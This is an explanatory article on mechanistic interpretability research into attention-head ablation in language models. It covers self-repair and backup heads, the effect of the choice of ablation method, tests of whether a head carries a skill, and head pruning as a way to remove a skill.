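Trained gates offer a quick way to check whether an ablation removed a skill. After ablating the five mathematics heads, for instance, an experimenter could freeze the model, train gates on the other 1,019 heads with mathematics problems, and test it on new ones. According to Nam and colleagues, fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. If the score recovered, the ablation had only blocked one route to the skill. The experimenter would also need to run the same procedure on a model that never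 had the skill, to confirm that training a thousand gates can't teach it arithmetic from scratch.

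## Circuit studies: how a model makes up for missing heads

Nam and colleagues found that several sets of heads can support the same task, so turning off one set may leave others that can still perform it. Circuit studies look at how this happens inside a model. They trace how heads pass information to one another on a narrow task, then remove some heads and measure how the later parts of the model respond. Those parts often offset some of the effect of the removal without further training, which is called self-repair.

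### The indirect-object circuit

The clearest case comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went into a shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The paper's main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

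The circuit they found works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Two induction heads contribute the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John".
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and change the queries of a later group of heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
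3. The later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to the name that is left and copy it into the residual stream at "to", which raises the score of "Mary".

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 are name movers. Wang and colleagues found them by replacing each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and letting the change affect the final scores only directly, not through other heads. They found two negative name movers in the same test. These heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

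The full circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues kept the output of each of these heads only at the token positions where it has a role in the circuit, and replaced all other head outputs with averages. The model retained 87% of its logit difference, so the circuit is nearly sufficient by the usual keep-only standard.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads write the answer.

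They then repeated their search on the damaged model and found other heads that now directly affected the final scores. They called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

The 26-head circuit includes the eight backups but is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared it with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. The two scores stayed close when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, such as the name movers. When the researchers searched for removals that would widen the gap between the scores, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A circuit that describes the intact model well can thus be poor at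 predicting what the model does after heads are removed.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so should reward a model for having spares. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They named the effect after the Hydra, a mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

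They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one entire attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and everything after it responds. If later layers did not compensate, the score should fall by at least the direct effect.

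When an attention layer was ablated, the leading answer's score usually fell by less than that layer had directly contributed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Some feed-forward networks lower the leading answer's score in the intact model, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted the answer was ablated.

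Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention did most of the repair after ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the feed-forward networks. At layer 23, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the repair across prompts. But the direct effect doesn't include a layer's influence through later layers. Ablating an early layer, for example, did a lot of damage even though its direct effect was almost zero.

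### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and 1,209 factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens for models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They defined repair as

$$\text{repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

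where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda studied each head on the 2% of tokens where it had its largest direct effect, since most heads do little on most tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed repair, but it was incomplete on average. The amount differed so much between heads that the researchers reject any simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" and give no overall figure.

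Repair also varied from token to token for the same head. On some tokens, ablating the head lowered the correct token's score by the head's full direct effect, and on others it raised the score. For a few heads, including L20H14 in Pythia-410M, a large direct effect on a token was almost no help in predicting how much the score would drop. Rushing and Nanda had expected cleaner results from single heads than from whole layers, but did not get them.

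### Repair by rescaling

Some of the repair comes from a part of the model that performs no task. Before a transformer converts the final vector into scores, layer normalization divides the vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, because heads that favour the right token tend to point the same way as the rest of the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, and all the remaining contributions get bigger. For a head with nothing after it except this step, the change in score is

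$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token scores 15, the head contributes 0.5 to that score, and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. Losing the head subtracts 0.51, but rescaling for the change in length adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$, which offsets more than half the loss, so the score falls by 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism contributes around 30%, but they describe that percentage in two ways. They calculate it as the restored score divided by the head's direct effect, while in their summary of the findings they call it 30% of the repair. If a model repaired half of a head's effect, for example, 30% of the effect would be 60% of the repair. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

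### Neurons that stop pushing back

The feed-forward response that McGrath and colleagues saw comes partly from a small number of neurons. The last feed-forward network in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens tested, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8. The neurons involved change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

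Many of these neurons lower the score that the head raises. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score of "Mary", and neurons that respond to its output subtract 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neurons from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3, which counts as a repair of 0.7 under the definition above. But nothing has taken over the head's work, and its whole net contribution is gone. Attention heads can respond in the same way. According to Rushing and Nanda, later research traced part of the repair in the indirect-object circuit to heads like the negative name movers, which oppose the answer less once the name movers are off.

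The source of the repair therefore matters for removing a skill. Rescaling multiplies all token scores by the same factor, so it can strengthen a surviving preference for the right answer but can't create one. Neurons that stop suppressing the right answer can't supply it either. The skill survives only if other parts of the model, such as the backup name movers, take over the task.

### Why later heads take over

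Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation for such takeovers that they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects the errors that remain. An early head that moves the name also leaves a signal that the name has been moved. Without that head the signal is missing, so a later head that can move the name does so.

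Backup name movers sit in later layers than the name movers, and on ordinary text they sometimes move names even when nothing has been ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. The term "backup" is therefore slightly misleading, because removing these heads would also remove their ordinary functions.

The hypothesis fits other heads less well. S-inhibition heads belong to a chain of several steps that a later layer can't easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda also mention informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, and suggest that some jobs may be so basic that the same heads always do them.

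### Five induction heads against a community

A study from August 2026 complicates that observation. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looks for heads that can work together by comparing their weights, without running the model on any text. Each head writes to certain directions in the residual stream and reads from others. For a writer with matrix $W$ and a later reader with matrix $R$, the coupling coefficient is

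$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 when the reader can pick up nothing that the writer sends, and it approaches 1 when both concentrate on the same direction. The map links pairs whose coupling is exceptionally high for heads that far apart, and a standard clustering method then sorts the linked heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five of the strongest induction heads and two of the three name movers.

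The study tested copying on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The gain from repetition is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The study used mean ablation. The last column shows the median result for five random sets of heads from outside the community, each the same size as the community.

| Model | Heads in the community | Gain lost, five induction heads off | Gain lost, whole community off | Gain lost, random heads off |
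|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |

Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The upper figure is from GPT-Neo, where even removing random heads did severe damage, so Wang treats that model as a caveat and not as evidence. Without GPT-Neo, the range is 3.6% to 60.8%.

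In GPT-2 medium, ablating five heads chosen for induction left copying almost intact, while ablating 47 heads nearly ended it. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda, because this experiment did not measure repair, meaning whether the remaining heads changed their output after the ablation. The model may already have had many redundant heads that all copy at the same time, so losing five of them might hardly lower the probability of the right token.

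The larger ablations are also harder to interpret. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community raised the loss on the first block from 12.56 to 14.73, which indicates general damage, and made the repeated block harder to predict than the first. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so a control matched layer by layer had to include 222 of the community's own heads. Ablating that control destroyed 90.5% of the gain. Ablating the random heads in the table did little harm in Pythia-2.8B, but those heads came from a different mix of layers.

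### What the larger removal costs

For GPT-2 small, Wang broke the community into parts and also measured the rise in loss on ordinary text:

| Heads off in GPT-2 small | Gain from repetition lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| One previous-token head (L4H11) | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
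| All 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

The losses from ablating the previous-token head and the other 24 heads separately add up to about 15% of the gain, but ablating all 25 together removes 73%. Each group evidently makes up for the loss of the other. Testing them only separately would have made both look unimportant, although this model can do little induction without at least one of them. The five induction heads and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. Their separate losses add up to 134%, well over the 94.7% lost when the whole community is ablated, which is what we would expect if induction takes several steps and breaking any of them stops it.

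As more heads are removed, the damage to ordinary text prediction grows faster than the skill declines. Removing the five induction heads takes away 61 points of the gain and raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.09, which makes perplexity about 9% higher. Removing the other 25 heads as well takes away another 34 points and brings the rise in loss to 0.51, or about 67% higher perplexity. In GPT-2 large, removing the whole community raised the loss by 4.8, which multiplies perplexity by more than 100. That model is broken, so its inability to copy is weak evidence that the community was specific to copying.

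Part of this damage comes from losing the skill itself, because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, and a model that can't copy will predict them less well. The study doesn't separate that part from other damage. It doesn't report text loss for the random controls or test any other skill. Two name movers are in the same community, so removing it might well damage the indirect-object task too.

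The study also removed directions from the residual stream instead of heads. In GPT-2 small, removing two directions at every layer destroyed 92.3% of the gain, about the same as removing the 30 heads, but it was less selective, raising the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, three times as much. In Pythia-6.9B, removing two of the 4,096 directions destroyed 89.5% of the gain and raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6.

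### Redundant syntax heads

Like copying, grammar has parallel routes, which Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*. In "He sat on the chair", grammarians link "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". Some heads follow the direct link and attend from "chair" to "sat". Others attend from "on" to "sat", skipping "chair".

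For each of the two patterns, Sashida and colleagues ranked heads by how often their largest attention weight fell on the right word. They then flattened the attention of the top 10%, so that those heads spread their weight evenly over earlier tokens while keeping their usual weight on the first one. Flattening leaves the head running, which makes it a milder intervention than removal. They tested GPT-2 XL on BLiMP, where a model must prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, and on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word:

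| Heads flattened in GPT-2 XL | Drop on BLiMP (points) | Drop on LAMBADA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the direct link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for the shortcut | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets together | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Flattening both sets together did slightly more damage than the two separate drops combined (6.16 and 29.87 points), even though some heads are in both sets. This would happen if each route partly covered for the other. The evidence is modest because the combined set contains more heads than either set alone, and damage often accelerates as more heads are removed. Flattening an equal number of random heads did less harm, but Sashida and colleagues did not measure whether heads on one route changed their output when the other route was disturbed.

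The heads also do much more than grammar. Flattening both sets lowered scores by 33 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, but by only 7 on BLiMP, which tests grammar. BLiMP scores have less room to fall because each question is a two-way choice, but the larger drop on LAMBADA still shows that the search did not isolate grammar. In Llama 3 8B, the effect of flattening the direct-link and shortcut heads differed less clearly from that of flattening random heads on LAMBADA.

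### Consequences for removing a skill

Because other heads can compensate for a removed one, an ablation score can understate what a head does in the intact model, though it still correctly measures the effect of that removal. The name mover heads write the answer in the indirect-object task, but a ranking based on removing them would put them near the bottom. So when removing a single head changes little, as in some of Michel's results, that is only weak evidence that the head does nothing.

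Rushing and Nanda think the problem is limited for researchers who only want to know which heads matter. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so incomplete repair will seldom make one of them look unimportant. They expect mistakes mainly among borderline heads, and on narrow tasks where repair can be complete. The indirect-object task is narrow in this sense, and so are many of the skills that people would want to remove.

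Removing a skill that has backup heads means removing the backups too. For name moving in GPT-2 small, that means removing at least 11 heads instead of three, and more backups might then appear. A greedy search like Bair's can find backups, but a search that ranks all heads once on the intact model will tend to miss them. Each further round of pruning is also likely to be less selective, because backups also do other things. For example, one of the eight backup name movers seems to track the subjects of clauses, which a model needs for far more than name moving.

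## How the choice of ablation changes the answer

The measured damage from removing a head depends on what replaces its output as well as on the head, because the later layers take the replacement as input. Zeros, an average output and the head's output on another text can give the same head very different scores, and can rank the heads differently.

### Lost information and false information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways that replacing a head's output can hurt a model. Deletion is the loss of what the head contributed about the particular input, and only this loss measures what the head was doing. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may clash with the rest of the computation and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

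Suppose, in an invented model, that a head writes the number 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural. A later layer has learned to subtract 10 and to use three times the remainder as the log-odds of a plural verb. The model then gives the right verb a probability of 95%. Half the sentences are plural, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the right verb's probability:

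| What replaces the head's output | Remainder after subtracting 10 | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (head on) | −1 or +1, always correct | 100% | 0.05 |
| Mean output (10) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Output from a random text | −1 or +1, at random | 50% | 1.55 |
| Zero | −10 | 50% | 15.0 |

All three ablations delete the same information and leave accuracy at chance, but their losses differ by a factor of more than 20. Zero ablation gives the later layer a remainder ten times larger than any in training, and the model then predicts with near certainty that every subject is singular. In a real model, many other parts use the same vector, so an extreme value could disrupt skills unrelated to verbs, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head served those skills.

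A mean can mislead in the other direction. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output on a text $x$ as

$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

where $\mu_h$ is the average over a reference set and $\delta_h(x)$ is the variation around it. Mean ablation leaves $\mu_h$ in place. If a head writes nearly the same signal on every arithmetic prompt, and the model needs that signal to start calculating, an average over arithmetic prompts preserves it. The score then barely drops, although deleting the head would end the skill. Function-vector heads come close to this case, since their average output over one task is what Todd and colleagues used to make a model perform that task.

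### The best constant

Li and Janson propose replacing the head's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M(x; a)$ is the model's prediction on $x$ with the head's output fixed at $a$, so the loss measures how far the ablated model departs from the intact one. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

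Optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with the constant that minimizes average loss, does the least damage of any replacement that ignores the input. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant is $a$. If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, its expected loss is an average of values of $g$, which can't be lower than the minimum of $g$. Zero, mean and resampling ablation all ignore the input, so any loss they cause beyond that of optimal ablation is due to spoofing.

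Li and Janson measured its size on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ablating attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. They also included ablation with a near copy, which uses the component's output on the same sentence with different names. They consider it the best of the earlier methods where it is possible, because the replacement fits nearly everything else in the sentence. For the typical (median) component:

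| Replacement | Optimal ablation's added loss as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with near-copy ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output from a random text | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Near copy | 88.9% | 1 |

Zero ablation made the typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did, and mean ablation made it look three times as important. Zero ablation also reordered the components considerably, as the correlation of 0.59 shows. However, the comparison uses near copies of the sentence as its standard, and these still carry most of the sentence's information.

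Optimal ablation can fail to remove a skill because its constant is fitted to prompts from one task and can capture whatever signal those prompts share, including the function vector. It also doesn't measure the effect of deleting a head. Cutting a head out of the weights is equivalent to writing zeros, so any disruption the zeros cause would also occur in the pruned model. An engineer could in principle avoid much of this disruption by deleting the head and adding a fixed vector to the layer's output, fitted on general text so that it doesn't supply the unwanted skill.

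### Scores for whole circuits

The choice of replacement matters even more in a keep-only test, which replaces nearly everything in the model at once. Li and Janson searched for circuits on the indirect-object task by choosing which connections between components to keep. With 1,000 connections kept, the loss was 88% lower when they replaced the rest with optimal constants than with resampled outputs, and 62% lower than with means.

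The choice of ablation also changed how good the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand looked. Under the older methods, automated searches found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than it did. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson suggest that spoofing by the parts outside the hand-made circuit had raised its loss under the older methods.

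Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows how much such scores depend on the ablation procedure. Replacing outputs outside the circuit with resampled values instead of means lowered the score, and averaging over a larger reference set raised it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero. Researchers who had started with one of those combinations might have chosen different connections and described a different algorithm.

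*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which selects heads for adapting models to low-resource languages, repeated its mean-ablation tests with zero ablation. Removing the selected heads still hurt performance, but scores varied more in tests that kept only a chosen set of heads. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a rival set of heads preserved much of the performance on its own, but removing it did far less harm than removing the main set. The paper suggests that the cause is redundancy or the removal of heads that interfere with the task. Both explanations fit the learned-mask results.

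### Corrupting the prompt

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied a related choice, which is how to corrupt the prompt in activation patching. This method runs the model on a corrupted prompt, then restores one component's original output to see how well this recovers the right answer. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", an experimenter can add random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" or replace the words with "The Colosseum".

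On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave a peak in the middle feed-forward layers two to five times as high as swapping words did. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, measured by the probability of the right name, each method detected six of the 13 known circuit heads, but not the same six. Noise also made L0H10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps.

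The noise seems to have both hidden the information and broken the circuit. In the intact model, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Swapping the names left the usual attention pattern in place. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention, recovered all of the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

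Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words wherever a suitable pair exists. They also advise against using probability as the score, because it can't fall below zero. After a swap, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so a head that lowers it could barely change the score. As a result, they missed the negative name mover L11H10 when they used probability but detected it when they used the logit difference.

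They argue that any intervention that puts a model in unfamiliar states, including ablation, has this problem. Their experiments don't compare zero ablation with mean ablation, however, so the evidence applies to ablation only by analogy. The direction of the error is hard to predict. When Li and Janson hid the subjects of factual prompts with an optimal constant instead of noise, the effect became more concentrated. Restoring the most important window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise, while restoring unimportant layers recovered less than it did with noise.

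### Heads that emerge in reasoning models

Despite these arguments, Park and colleagues used zero ablation. They compared models before and after training for long written reasoning, and called a head emergent if it was in the traced circuit only after training. Training on worked solutions, including those of a stronger model, steadily added many emergent heads. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, switched a smaller number on and off during training.

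To test whether the emergent heads matter, they zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The tests were two American mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The "base-model heads" belonged only to the circuit from before training, and the "trivia heads" to a circuit for general-knowledge questions:

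| Model | Heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| | Emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| | Base-model heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| | Trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| | Emergent heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
| | Base-model heads | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |
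| | Trivia heads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 79.5% |

In the smaller model, zeroing the emergent heads lowered every score, but zeroing the base-model heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, zeroing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. The AIME score rose by 13.3 points, or four of the exam's 30 questions a year. Park and colleagues read the gains as a sign that some heads confuse the model.

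The paper gives two reasons for using zero ablation. First, the study was meant to find out what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely, which zero ablation tests directly. Second, a faithful average is hard to build for open-ended mathematics, because the prompts differ in length and content and a head may behave differently at each stage of a solution. In a pilot on AMC with the smaller model, mean ablation of either five emergent heads or five base-model heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers concluded that this version of mean ablation hardly distinguished the two groups.

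The pilot is weak evidence for zero ablation, because the two groups of heads may matter equally on that test. If zeroing separated them by disrupting the model more in one case, the sharper contrast would be an artefact. The same doubt applies to the smaller model's collapse without its trivia heads. Its score of zero on four exams suggests that the ablation broke the model, perhaps because the group contained a universal head. The comparison did not include random heads, so we don't know how often zeroing five to ten heads breaks a model of this size.

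In Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off, zeroing the heads that were active only in that mode raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 36.6%, while halving their output lowered it to 20.0%. If the heads were simply harmful, halving their output should have helped a little. Either the effect isn't proportional to how much of the output is removed, or the answers to two or three questions changed by chance. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

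### A head can be needed without carrying the skill

Even a large drop that survives every choice of replacement doesn't show that the skill is in the head. A study from June 2026, revised that August, sets out four kinds of evidence about a head's role, each stronger in a different way:

1. Ablating the head harms one kind of question more than others.
2. A simple classifier can predict from the head's output which operation the prompt asks for.
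3. After an ablation, putting back the head's original output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the first one.

The tests used instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered sums, comparing numbers, classifying numbers as odd, even, prime or composite, ordering dates, and clock times, with factual recall as a control. There were 25 questions of each kind. Heads were ranked by selectivity,

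$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

where $\Delta_f(h)$ is the fall in the right answer's log-probability on family $f$ with head $h$ zeroed. Ablating the top five heads was cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type. In Mistral, the five heads chosen for sums did as much harm to another type.

In the transfer test, a source prompt might ask for the largest of four numbers and the target prompt for the smallest of the same four. If the head carries the operation, copying its output from the source run into the target run should push the model towards the largest. One control copies from a prompt that asks for the same operation as the target in different words, and another from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation. These controls help detect patches that change the answer for some other reason.

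| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the source's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, classifying numbers | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.21 |

The control weakens the apparent success in Qwen. A source prompt with the same calculation as the target moved the score even more, by +1.34, so the head seems to have carried something general about the source prompt. None of the heads tested passed the transfer test cleanly, although all of them had passed the other three tests or came from a set that had.

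The classifier test was the easiest to pass. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the question types at least as well as the selected heads did. Information about the task is evidently spread widely through the model, so finding it in one head does little to distinguish that head from others.

A null result in the transfer test is informative only if the method can detect a transferable operation where one exists. Inserting a known function vector into an incomplete prompt raised Qwen's success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model trained for the purpose, one of three training runs produced a state that could override the prompt. The method can therefore detect a transferable operation in some settings, but its failures can't rule out that a group of heads or a feed-forward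 network carries the operation. The full set of controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation.

The head lists may help explain the arithmetic results. In the study's Llama model, L16H21 ranked first for clock times and L15H13 fifth for dates, but neither was among the top five for sums. Bair and colleagues found that the heads with these labels were the two most important for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. The selectivity formula implies that zeroing L15H13 lowered the log-probability of the right date by 0.79 and that of another type of answer by about 0.72. If the two studies used the same version of the model, this is what one would expect of heads that fetch numbers for several purposes. Ranking by selectivity would place such heads lower on the list for sums, whereas a search on a mathematics benchmark alone would place them at the top.

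A head can also represent something the model doesn't need from it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 59 models that had heads for detecting a sentence's main auxiliary verb. Replacing those heads' attention with its average pattern, or spreading it evenly, had almost no effect on how the models generalised, and all 59 still scored perfectly on familiar sentences. In a separate task with brackets, one attention pattern predicted that a model would follow the hierarchical rule, yet ablating that pattern made models follow the rule more.

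Deleting a head immediately removes a skill only if the skill needs that head. But a needed head may only maintain information from the prompt or deliver the operands, rather than perform the skill's computation. In that case the skill could return, as it might after the mathematics heads are deleted.

### What an ablation report should contain

A report of ablation results should first establish that the code ablates the head it names. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that did not. Each head of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, and the output matrix mixes those of all 12 heads in a layer into a vector of 768. The code zeroed 64 entries of this mixed vector, which removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those measured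 by zeroing the correct 64 numbers before mixing, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

Accuracy may not show damage when it is near 100% or at 0%. GPT-2 small got 99.5% on Huang's copying task and 0% on sums, so Huang used the log-probability of the right answer, which still changes in both cases.

Researchers should also choose heads on one set of examples, test them on another, and compare them with many random draws of heads. Huang selected five heads on 100 copying examples. On 100 new examples, zeroing these heads one at a time lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind matched the selected five.

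The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Their effect on copying was 0.139 larger than their effect on sums, but about 8% of random sets of heads matched that difference. In a larger run, planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. Sums are also a poor comparison because the intact model can't do them. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the same head-selection procedure did pass the specificity test.

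A complete report would also say what replaced the heads' outputs, which texts were used to compute any average, and what the results were with at least one other replacement. Huang used only zeros and names this as a limitation.

### Which findings depend on the method

The choice of ablation made little difference for the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing their outputs with means instead of zeros changed the drop on plain sums only from 60.2 to 55.4 points, and the drop on general benchmarks was 1.0 point with either method. Yin and Steinhardt's ordering of function-vector and induction heads also stayed the same with zeros, means and resampled outputs. In both cases the heads had large effects, and heads with large effects are the least likely to change rank when the replacement changes.

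The rankings of moderately important heads are much less reliable, as are the percentages that describe how complete a circuit is. The division of Park's heads into reasoning heads and others is also much less reliable, and the pilot using mean ablation did not reproduce it.

The finding of universal heads may depend most on the choice of ablation. Bair and colleagues identified these heads with zero ablation, and their comparison with mean ablation covers only the five mathematics heads. L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens every text, so it may write almost the same vector each time, in which case zero ablation exaggerates the head's importance. Four of Huang's five heads are also in the first two layers of their model. If replacing these heads' outputs with their means restored most of the lost abilities, the damage would come from a missing constant, which an engineer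 could add back after pruning.

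## Head pruning compared with other ways of removing a skill

Most studies so far switched heads off to learn what they do. Bair and colleagues, for example, describe their goal as locating skills, and distinguish it from unlearning, where the goal is to make a model reliably lose something it has learned. Besides pruning heads, an engineer who wants a model to unlearn a skill can remove smaller units, such as single neurons, or keep every unit and adjust the weights slightly throughout the model.

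### Scoring units on two kinds of text

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, pruned models to remove their programming skill, whereas most earlier work pruned models to reduce computation. Their method, selective pruning, compares how active each unit is on text the model should forget and on text it should retain. The forget text was code from GitHub, and the retain text was the Pile, a large general text collection, with most of its code filtered out.

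The importance of unit $n$ on a dataset $D$ is the average size of its activation $z_n$, and its score is a ratio of two importances:

$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|, \qquad \text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text scores about 3, and one that averages 0.5 on both scores about 1. Pochinkov and Schoots set the highest-scoring 2% of units to zero, remeasured all the activations in the pruned model, and repeated this up to 50 times. They remeasured because self-repair can activate backup units after each step.

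The method takes little compute. It uses a sample of 100,000 token predictions, and every experiment ran on a single consumer graphics card. But the score measures how active a unit is, not what the model loses without it. A unit that matters only for code but is equally active on both kinds of text gets a score of about 1, so it would survive many rounds of pruning.

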